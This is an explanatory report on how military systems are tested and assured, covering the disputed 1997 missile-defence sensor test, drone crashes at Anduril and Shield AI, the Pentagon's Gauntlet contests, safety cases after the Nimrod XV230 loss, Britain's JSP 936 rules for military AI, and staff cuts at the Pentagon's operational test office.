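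GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, Subrata Ghoshroy (2005), later disowned the report in a letter to Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had requested it. Ghoshroy wrote that Berman had asked whether TRW had falsified or covered up data, but GAO's lawyers replaced that question with the one about disclosure. They reasoned, by his account, that a contractor who had told the government what it was doing could not be liable under the False Claims Act. He also doubted that the August meeting took place, because the official concerned was meeting criminal investigators on one of the dates offered for it.

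His letter gives one side of an internal dispute, and he had agreed to the report before GAO published it. By his own account, GAO's inspector general found only a procedural lapse, the failure to tell Berman formally that the question had changed. Readers can confirm the change in the published report, which opens with the question about disclosure.

People then took more from GAO's findings than GAO had claimed. Fox News, in *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*, reported that investigators had found that the sensor could not tell a warhead from decoys. Berman said GAO had verified many of Schwartz's allegations. GAO had confirmed that TRW used selected data, but this did not show that the software had failed.

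In February 2003 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss Schwartz's suit under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when its release would harm national security. Berman and Senator Charles Grassley, who had sponsored the modern version of the False Claims Act, objected. In *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Berman's office argued that a court could hear at least some of the case because GAO had written an unclassified report on the same facts. The suit ended without a ruling on whether TRW's claim was true. Schwartz had also sued Raytheon, and in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit because the government had determined that it threatened military secrets.

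### The buyer's legal protections

Buyers have simpler protections than a fraud suit. Under the usual American supply contract, the government may inspect and test goods before it accepts them, and reject any that fall short. After accepting them, it can generally reverse that decision only because of hidden defects, fraud or a mistake so gross that it amounts to fraud. Officials can also let a company ship goods without a government inspection if it signs a certificate that they meet the contract, which makes the company legally accountable for that claim.

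An acceptance test can only be as demanding as the contract. If the contract requires a drone that flies ten kilometres and doesn't mention jamming, a drone that crashes when jammed will pass. Contracts for learned software are especially prone to such gaps, because the buyer must specify in advance which conditions matter and often learns this from the failures.

Under the False Claims Act, a dishonest company can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. But the person suing has to show that the claim was false, that the company knew it or was reckless about it, and that it mattered to the decision to pay. Steven Mateski, a former Raytheon engineer, brought a $1 billion suit over satellite sensors in 2006. Reuters' *Raytheon whistleblower lawsuit dismissed* reports that a judge threw it out because he had not adequately alleged either a false claim or that Raytheon's actions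 affected payment. It is harder to prove that a fault mattered if officials went on paying after they heard of it. Officials at an Army legal office told GAO that fewer than 10% of these suits succeeded when the Justice Department stayed out.

Secrecy hurts plaintiffs most because they have to prove their case. In 1991 Circuit Judge Winter ruled on a wrongful-death suit against the manufacturers of a missile defence that had allegedly failed to protect a US Navy frigate. He held that the government had properly invoked the state secrets privilege, which left the plaintiff without enough evidence to make even an initial case. Later rulings make press reports a poor substitute for the withheld evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* explains that the Supreme Court decided in its 2021 term that a court cannot treat classified information as unprotected merely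 because it seems to be public, if the government has neither confirmed nor denied it. Berman's argument might survive that ruling because the Pentagon had reviewed GAO's report before its release, but a whistleblower relying on leaks would be in a weaker position.

Classification can also stop outside experts from checking a claim long before anyone sues. In its *Assessment* of the missile-defence programme, the Union of Concerned Scientists accepted that artificial tests may suit an early stage of development but said they reveal little about realistic performance. It could say this because the test conditions were public. When the Missile Defense Agency decided to classify information about later intercept tests, the group warned that the agency's claims would become nearly impossible to check.

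### Anduril and the case for failing often

Many newer defence companies say openly that their tests fail, and argue that this is a strength. Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, sells drones, interceptors and software called Lattice that runs groups of uncrewed vehicles. In November 2025 two news organisations reported its failures within a day of each other. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* excerpts the Reuters account, which drew on an Air Force test summary. In one test, a military plane released one of Anduril's Altius drones over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test.

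The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) gave the other account. According to the summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down during a Navy exercise in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. A mechanical fault also damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter, the Fury, before a planned flight. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua, relaying the same reporting, adds that sailors warned of a threat to life during the boat exercise, that an interceptor test started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and that soldiers of Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets.

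Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad publicity came from rivals trying to knock down a company that had disrupted their industry. DroneXL (2025) reports that Britain had agreed to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy for £30 million, and that the Ministry of Defence said the navy was satisfied with them, while Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

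Anduril's general argument is good. A company that finds a fault on its own range loses a drone, but the same fault found in combat may kill a crew. Company tests are also far quicker than large government ones. After its 1997 and 1998 sensor flights, the missile-defence programme planned 19 more flight tests over seven years, while a small-drone company can fly that many in a morning. Even TRW's disputed flight was useful as an experiment. Within six months the companies had told their customer about the cooling failure, the false alarms and the poor calibration, and in most cases had fixes in place or under way for the next flight. If companies lost a contract after every public failure, their engineers would have a reason to avoid demanding tests.

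Using the same flights both to find faults and to prove reliability is a problem. If engineers changed the Altius after each crash, few of its 2,000 flight hours are good evidence about the version on sale. Calling failures "isolated" is also a claim about their rate. To check it, a buyer needs the number of failures and the number of tests, and Anduril gave only a loose figure for the tests. A company that learns from crashes should have a log of faults and fixes, and a failure rate that drops from one version to the next. That log would persuade a buyer more than any total of hours.

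Anduril doesn't seem to have lost its largest prospects because of the reports. In an article on the Fury's second exercise with an Air Force unit, Defense Daily reported that the service had picked the Fury and a General Atomics aircraft in June 2026 for the next stage of its uncrewed fighter programme.

### V-BAT

The public learned of the Eglin crashes because the Air Force had recorded them. Shield AI, an American company that investors valued at $12.7 billion in March 2026, lost dozens of drones in its own tests and training, and the public learned how many only from a news investigation. Its V-BAT drone takes off and lands vertically and costs about $1 million. The Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military startup* (Jeans, 2026), drew on interviews with 21 former employees, executives and investors, along with company presentations,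 a whistleblower complaint and a lawsuit.

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet in 18 months. One crash started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres. In February 2026 the company paused flights for several weeks to find the causes. Shield AI did not comment on the internal crashes. It said that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, that such mishaps were common for a drone of this kind, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

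Those figures are less reassuring than they sound because they omit information needed to calculate exact crash rates. The company did not say how many hours customers had flown since early 2025, so the rate for their 10 mishaps is unknown. If the 18,000 hours include the internal fleet, its more than 50 crashes mean that it lost a drone more often than once every 360 hours, since those hours could not all have been flown within the 18 months. Some of the crashes may have resulted from hard testing, but the company gave no breakdown separating deliberate risks from ordinary training flights.

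The V-BAT has also injured people. Its propeller partially severed a US Navy official's fingers during a test, after which Shield AI fitted new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. In 2025 Ryan Tseng, who then ran the company, called the result "just a radically better airplane". On 12 May 2026, during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and broke a third. Shield AI blamed an unspecified violation of safety procedures and ruled out a product defect. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. A safety violation would not rule out a design flaw, since a machine that can cause such an injury after one procedural mistake may also be badly designed.

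The most serious allegations come from Jacob Miller, a former product manager. In a complaint to the Department of Labor, he alleged that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when someone was piloting it manually. He also alleged that the company falsified or removed data in its internal crash reports and used the altered data to win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and five governments. Ukraine declined to comment, and the others did not respond to Reuters. Shield AI said it believed his claims lacked merit and that it would fight them.

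Miller is suing Shield AI, so his account needs independent support, which exists for one part of it. According to Claims Journal (2026), his lawsuit describes a flight in July 2025 in which a pilot swerved to avoid an autonomous aircraft, injuring his child, who was on board. The suit says that the company refused to report the incident and promoted the pilot. Two other people told Reuters that a Cessna carrying two employees and a child had to steer away from a V-BAT that July. The V-BAT was being tested on its ability to detect other aircraft and had failed to detect the Cessna. Reuters's sources confirm the near miss but not the promotion or the refusal to report it. No such support has emerged for the claims about the Greek demonstration and the altered reports. If the allegation about Greece is true, counting successful flights would not have exposed the deception, because the flight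 itself would have looked like a success. The customer would have needed the control logs to detect it.

Miller sat on Shield AI's Mishap Review Board, which oversaw investigations of crashes and injuries, and says the company removed him after he complained about safety. A law firm that the company hired looked into air safety concerns, but its findings are not public. Crashes in a company's own fleet don't lead to public reports like those from the Air Force's accident boards.

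Meanwhile, Shield AI (2026) announced in April that the Navy had chosen it to compete for up to $800 million in surveillance work, and claimed that its V-BAT drone had produced "more operational outcomes" than any other drone of its class. The term "operational outcome" has no agreed definition, and neither did Boeing's "excellent".

The Pentagon kept backing Shield AI despite the crashes. It had awarded the company a contract for the X-BAT, a much larger drone that should cost about $30 million each and, according to a company presentation, use the V-BAT's flight controls. Asked whether that reliance was a concern, a spokesperson told Reuters that the department's mandate was to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale". Williams (2026) reported in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* that the Navy put another $150 million into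 the X-BAT in October 2026. Fifty lost V-BATs cost about $50 million, but fifty lost X-BATs would cost about $1.5 billion, so the argument that failure is cheap weakens as aircraft become more expensive.

### The Gauntlet contests

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, tests drones in its "Gauntlet" contests. Companies bring their drones to a military base, service members fly them, and officials rank the results and buy from the leaders. Companies still decide what to enter, but unlike in their own tests, they don't choose the location or the operators and can't hide a bad flight.

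The first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. Officials ranked deep strikes and close-quarters battle separately. Perennial Autonomy came first in deep strike and Neros in close-quarters battle, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the firms that placed. Doing well in one category didn't guarantee doing well in the other, since ORQA US came second in close-quarters battle but missed the deep-strike leaderboard, while Skycutter placed fourth in deep strike but missed the close-quarters one.

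Officials presented the second contest as a major advance. All 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, they wrote, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. The two figures may not be comparable, because the newer one counts types of drone and the older one seems to count individual drones. If each drone of a type has a 24% chance of reaching the target distance, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is above 99%. The drones may have improved as much as officials suggested, but showing that would require the share of flights that reached 15 kilometres.

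A ranking also shows which drone did best on the day, but not whether it was good enough. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the contests, published the figures. It has no stake in which company wins, but it has a purchasing target to meet and an interest in the programme looking successful. An operational tester outside the programme would be better placed to say that none of the entries was ready.

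Companies can also build the drones they bring to a contest with unusual care, whereas the 60,000 will come off production lines. Acceptance tests could cheaply address much of this problem. If inspectors picked 59 drones at random from a large batch and all of them worked, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the batch was defective.

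## Written safety cases and their independent assessors

An acceptance test can show that a drone works, but not that troops can use it safely around other people. To show that, British forces use a safety case, a method that spread through heavy industry. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to use safety cases to demonstrate to themselves that their work was safe. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the people accountable for the risk to life from a British military aircraft must now use a safety case to show how they manage that risk.

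### Claims, arguments and the hazard log

A safety case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Its writers break this claim into smaller ones until a test result, calculation or inspection can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim. Engineers often draw it as a chart, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

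The hazard log supports the argument. It is a running list of the ways the system could hurt someone, with each hazard's cause, control measure and status. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells project teams to mark a hazard as closed when it no longer applies, and never to delete it. A later reader can then see what the team knew at the time.

Several people sign the resulting report, but their signatures can mean less than they appear to. Under a 2007 Ministry of Defence procedure, someone who "agrees" a report confirms only that, to their knowledge, it fairly represents the situation.

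An independent assessor is an expert from outside the team that wrote the case. The assessor should read the argument and its evidence, check the hazard ratings, look for missing hazards and tell the buyer whether the conclusion follows. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* lists five people who should be present before a project's safety committee makes a decision. The list includes the designer and the safety case report's author but no independent assessor, although a project can add one.

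### A supply vehicle with no driver

Suppose the army wants an autonomous vehicle to carry ammunition along forest tracks. Its makers claim it can drive safely at up to 15 km/h in daylight near soldiers on foot. Camera software recognises people and steers around them. If that fails, a separate laser sensor applies the brakes when anything comes within eight metres.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence | Status |
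|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a soldier on the track | Camera software, then laser sensor | 300 encounters without a collision; braking tests on dry ground | Closed |
| Loses its radio link | Stops after two seconds | 50 trials with the radio switched off | Closed |
| Tips over on a slope | Refuses slopes above 20 degrees | Maker's calculation | Open |

The assessor should check the closed hazards as well as the open one. If the 300 encounters were independent, they support a collision rate below about 1% in the conditions tested. The braking evidence is weaker. At 15 km/h the vehicle covers 4.2 metres a second. If the sensor takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the vehicle by 3 metres per second every second, it stops in about 5 metres. On wet mud, where the brakes might slow it only a third as quickly, it needs about 11 metres but has only eight after the sensor detects something.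 The team could limit the speed on mud to 10 km/h, so that the vehicle again stops in about 5 metres, or restrict the claim to dry ground.

The assessor then asks infantry soldiers what they do on forest tracks and learns that they lie down when shot at. The laser scans 60 centimetres above the ground, so it would miss soldiers lying down, and everyone in the 300 encounters was standing. Checking the log line by line would not have revealed this hazard, because nobody had recorded it.

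The team needs an early version of the safety argument before it has most of its evidence, because Ministry of Defence guidance requires a safety assessment before service personnel can help test the vehicle in a trial.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a British Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but a Royal Air Force board of inquiry had photographs and recording equipment from the site. It concluded that fuel had probably escaped during or after air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

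In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. His review, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), had no statutory powers. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that it was based in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, yet named the people it blamed.

Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the British company responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the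 loss.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had not read them carefully either, and then rated H73 "Tolerable".

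QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but its customer was the project team that needed the safety case finished. The team also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. Nobody involved was responsible for telling the ministry as a whole that the work was incomplete.

### How the exercise became paperwork

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft and its use had changed. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, had added a cooling system connected to the hot ducts in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The RAF then used the ageing fleet more intensively over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

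People who already believed the Nimrod aircraft was safe had little reason to look for hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write its safety case, and that few there knew it existed. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

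He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long reports about it, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked that the process had been followed and paid less attention to whether the conclusions were right. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash.

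Financial pressure and reorganisation made matters worse. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and a chapter of the review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, describes how safety and airworthiness ceased to be the top priority. Haddon-Cave blamed the failure on structure, culture and procedure. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier" approach to safety.

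### The companies' replies and the reforms

The day after the Haddon-Cave report was published, BAE Systems admitted failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The company also said the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it needed time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

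Haddon-Cave could identify only the most likely source of the fuel, so BAE Systems had a point about the cause. But he had no doubt that the hot duct ignited it, and however the fuel got there, the company had not assessed the hazard from that duct.

In December 2009 the government announced the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, changes to airworthiness management and a different relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the Nimrod's failings.

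Other changes took longer or didn't happen. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", write them in-house and give operators and maintainers a major role, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls them safety cases. Its audits later found that people understood them poorly, especially while buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. Too many were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim. In 2016, ten years after the crash, a research report made recommendations on this, which the authority accepted.

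### The rules for military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets the rules for British military AI. It covers target-recognition software, autonomous vehicles and decision-support systems, among others.

JSP 936 covers AI within the safety case for the whole system instead of creating a separate one. The project team must identify the hazards that AI introduces, pass them to the people responsible for the system's safety and include them in that safety case. The ministry is responsible for the safety argument, but much of the evidence comes from suppliers, who must show that they have suitable people, processes and evidence to support it. If suppliers build on other companies' software or on open-source code, they must explain why this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. When a supplier's evidence falls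 short, the ministry's team may have to do extra checks.

Each project also needs an ethical risk assessment, which covers reliability and physical harm as well as bias. The overall risk rating determines who must approve the project. A service command or equivalent organisation can approve projects rated minor or moderate. Projects with major risks go to bodies such as the ministry's investment committee, and those with the most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

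The rating depends on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. If the supply vehicle's team trusts its laser sensor too much, it will rate the project's risk too low, and a less senior person will approve the project. The Nimrod team made a similar error with H73.

Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. For large or ethically risky projects, the ministry recommends but does not require an independent ethics check. The reviewers named in JSP 936 are mostly officials of the same ministry that wants the system.

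### When the model changes

Suppose the maker retrains the supply vehicle's camera software to recognise soldiers in snow. JSP 936 requires the team to test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The team would therefore test that the vehicle detects soldiers in snow and still detects them in summer woodland. Before using the retrained model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about its known errors, its weaknesses and the conditions it suits.

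The ministry sets no minimum number of tests and leaves the team to judge how much of the old evidence still applies after the system is retrained. If none of it did, the team would have to repeat its 300 encounters each time.

After a system enters service, its users must monitor its performance and check that conditions still match those it was approved for. They must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right level of management has reviewed it. The ministry accepts that AI may sometimes be too hard to assure, and forbids its use in those cases.

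### Evidence from the first two years

The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. It says teams that cannot comply yet should understand the risk and plan how to comply. In May 2024 the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to apply the policy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which also record a warning that responsible AI "is not free".

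There is little public evidence on how well the rules work, and most of it comes from the ministry. In its 2025 progress report, as summarised by UK Defence Journal, the ministry said that every major organisation had appointed its senior officer, but this doesn't show whether any officer has delayed or rejected a system. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936 by analysing its requirements. This method can identify unclear rules but can't measure how often teams follow them. No independent audit of projects appears to be public. Military Ethics, a website that supports discussion of the rules, lists the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, as unavailable to the general public.

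### Do safety cases invite the wrong answer?

Critics object that people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they collect supporting evidence and stop looking for problems. Haddon-Cave shared this worry and called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He warned that a chart with "the system is safe" at the top can lead people to fit the argument to that conclusion.

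Defenders reply that a written argument lets readers see its assumptions. The Nimrod case partly supports them, because the log listed H73 and its status. The project team and QinetiQ could have found the gap just by reading BAE Systems' reports, and Haddon-Cave later used the same records to show who had missed it. He called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them.

In September 2010, ministry staff examining BAE Systems' safety case for the replacement Nimrod found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report reposted on an aviation forum as *Nimrod MRA.4*. A forum copy is weak evidence, but if the account is right, officials caught a hazard much like H73 by checking the case against the aircraft, which QinetiQ had failed to do.

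Individual accidents and near misses can't show how many crashes safety cases have prevented, so neither side can settle the argument with numbers. The Nimrod evidence does suggest that who reads a safety case matters more than its format, and it shows why those readers need a reason to disagree. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that organisations need one person to build the case and another to attack it, and often lack the second. He and his colleague John McDermid also proposed that authors argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and list where more work is needed.

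Machine learning makes the independent assessor's job harder. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with industry and other interested groups, notes that different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, that auditors need expertise in both safety and data science, and that suppliers may want to hide parts of the argument to protect their intellectual property. If the supply vehicle's maker kept its training data secret, an assessor could still check the braking distances, but not whether the camera software had been trained on any pictures of soldiers lying down.

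## Government operational tests and the cuts to the office that oversees them

Operational testers collect their own evidence by having ordinary troops use the system, whereas a safety assessor judges evidence that other people have collected. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees the most important operational tests, now has just over a third of the civilian posts it had in May 2025.

### Why Congress wanted a separate office

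Before DOT&E existed, the officers who scored a weapon's tests answered to the service that wanted to buy it. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress was pushed to change this by scandals over the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office, and Congress created DOT&E in 1983.

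Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) traces the office's creation to the Bradley, an armoured infantry vehicle that was far into development before the Army had a full test programme for it. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a 1986 law also made DOT&E responsible for live-fire tests, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley. In these tests, testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to learn whether it and its crew would survive.

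### An operational test, step by step

Suppose the imaginary uncrewed jet is ready for its operational test. The service drafts a master plan for all the programme's testing and a detailed plan for each trial. DOT&E must approve the operational and live-fire parts, and the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) sets the procedures for writing them. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the plan must cover the expected conditions and threats, use jets like those the factory will deliver, and include checks on any simulation used in place of flying. The programme must also have the money to carry it out.

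In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E approved 28 master plans or strategies and 87 test plans. It rejected one master plan and one test plan, because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to check their simulations. The low number of rejections understates DOT&E's scrutiny, because it often attached conditions to its approvals, for example when a plan neglected arctic or tropical weather, and because plans change a lot before approval. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a master plan needs many rounds of revision to make sure it leaves out nothing important.

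The test team then needs fighters, radars and jammers that behave like an opponent's, but American ranges have too few of them. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to play the attacker when it tests air-defence sensors, and the Navy lacks a mobile target that can convincingly imitate a diesel-electric submarine. When the Navy tested recent electronic warfare equipment for its ships, it had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. For uncrewed systems, DOT&E wants ranges where testers can safely operate many vehicles at once, and a realistic simulated range that can run an autonomous system's actual hardware and software.

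Ordinary pilots and mechanics operate the jet. For major programmes, American law bars the manufacturer's staff from taking part in the test unless the military also plans to rely on them in combat. A company engineer therefore couldn't step in to track objects by hand, as Boeing's engineer did in 1997. Testers also survey the users about workload, fatigue and frustration, which often can't be measured any other way.

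The service's test command evaluates the results. Robin Locksley, who ran the Navy's command until June 2026, said its aim was to "prevent discovery in combat", according to DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, a military news release. DOT&E does its own evaluation, first checking whether the test was good enough to judge the system by. In 2025 it rated testing as adequate for 16 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four.

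DOT&E then judges the system itself. A system is effective if troops can complete their missions with it, suitable if it is reliable and safe enough to keep in use, and survivable if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

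The 2025 figures cover too few systems to show that weapons are getting worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. The nine-year figures are more informative. DOT&E rated only about half of the systems fully effective, even though companies and programme offices had usually been testing them for years. Some programme offices must have known about the faults, but many problems clearly remain undiscovered or unrepaired after earlier testing.

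In 10 of the 28 system evaluations DOT&E published in 2025, early testing had produced too little data for a full assessment. One reason the office gave for calling tests inadequate was that a military service had begun fielding a system before any operational test.

DOT&E reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It cannot cancel a programme, but by law a major programme cannot go into full production until DOT&E has reported on it, whether or not the report is favourable. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, called DOT&E "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it tells Congress when they don't.

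### The manual for AI and autonomous systems

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a new Instruction 5000.98 on operational testing, with accompanying manuals. One of them, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Part of the manual's authority comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, whose 2023 version requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The instruction also covers systems that the Pentagon buys by non-standard routes, so in principle it still applies to a drone that is bought quickly.

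The manual still seems to be in force. It was on DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* page in March 2026, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the instruction in June. But DOT&E has said it will overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals, so the AI manual may change soon.

Procedures also can't make up for test methods that don't exist yet. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging. The office is also writing a guidebook on autonomous systems, which have no operator to step in when an enemy interferes.

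DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes specialists in software integration and data analysis. By then it had closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices already did. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and gave it seven days to end contractor support. After a 60-day "acclimation period", the director could ask the Deputy Secretary for more money.

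Congress asked GAO, its auditor, to examine the results. For *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, GAO reviewed staffing data and interviewed officials. DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 afterwards and 45 by January 2026.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
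| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 column totals only 89, presumably because GAO left out units that later closed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation eliminated two directorates, one for emerging technology and one for networks, space and missile defence. DOT&E has rebuilt its space and cyber staff fastest. The groups for aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, which would oversee most autonomous systems, fell from 48 posts to 19.

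The loss of contractors immediately disrupted DOT&E's work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, does much of DOT&E's technical analysis and manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When work on the institute's contract stopped, DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programmes. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

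DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They did not know enough about electronic warfare, which includes the jamming an enemy would use against drones. DOT&E had also lost its senior-executive deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's in dealings with the services. Action officers took on those jobs as well as their own.

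### Why the published figures differ

News reports variously put the staff cut at just over half, 74% or 80%. GAO's figures imply that DOT&E lost 76% of its authorised civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, which would make the cut in filled posts about 72%.

Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the lowest estimate, a fall from about 94 staff to 46, including military personnel. That starting figure is hard to reconcile with 106 filled civilian posts, so GAO's audited numbers are a safer guide. Zacharias's figure of 80% includes contractors. The widely reported budget cut of nearly 80% is consistent with a projected saving of $300 million a year from the roughly $389 million that the magazine gives for fiscal 2025.

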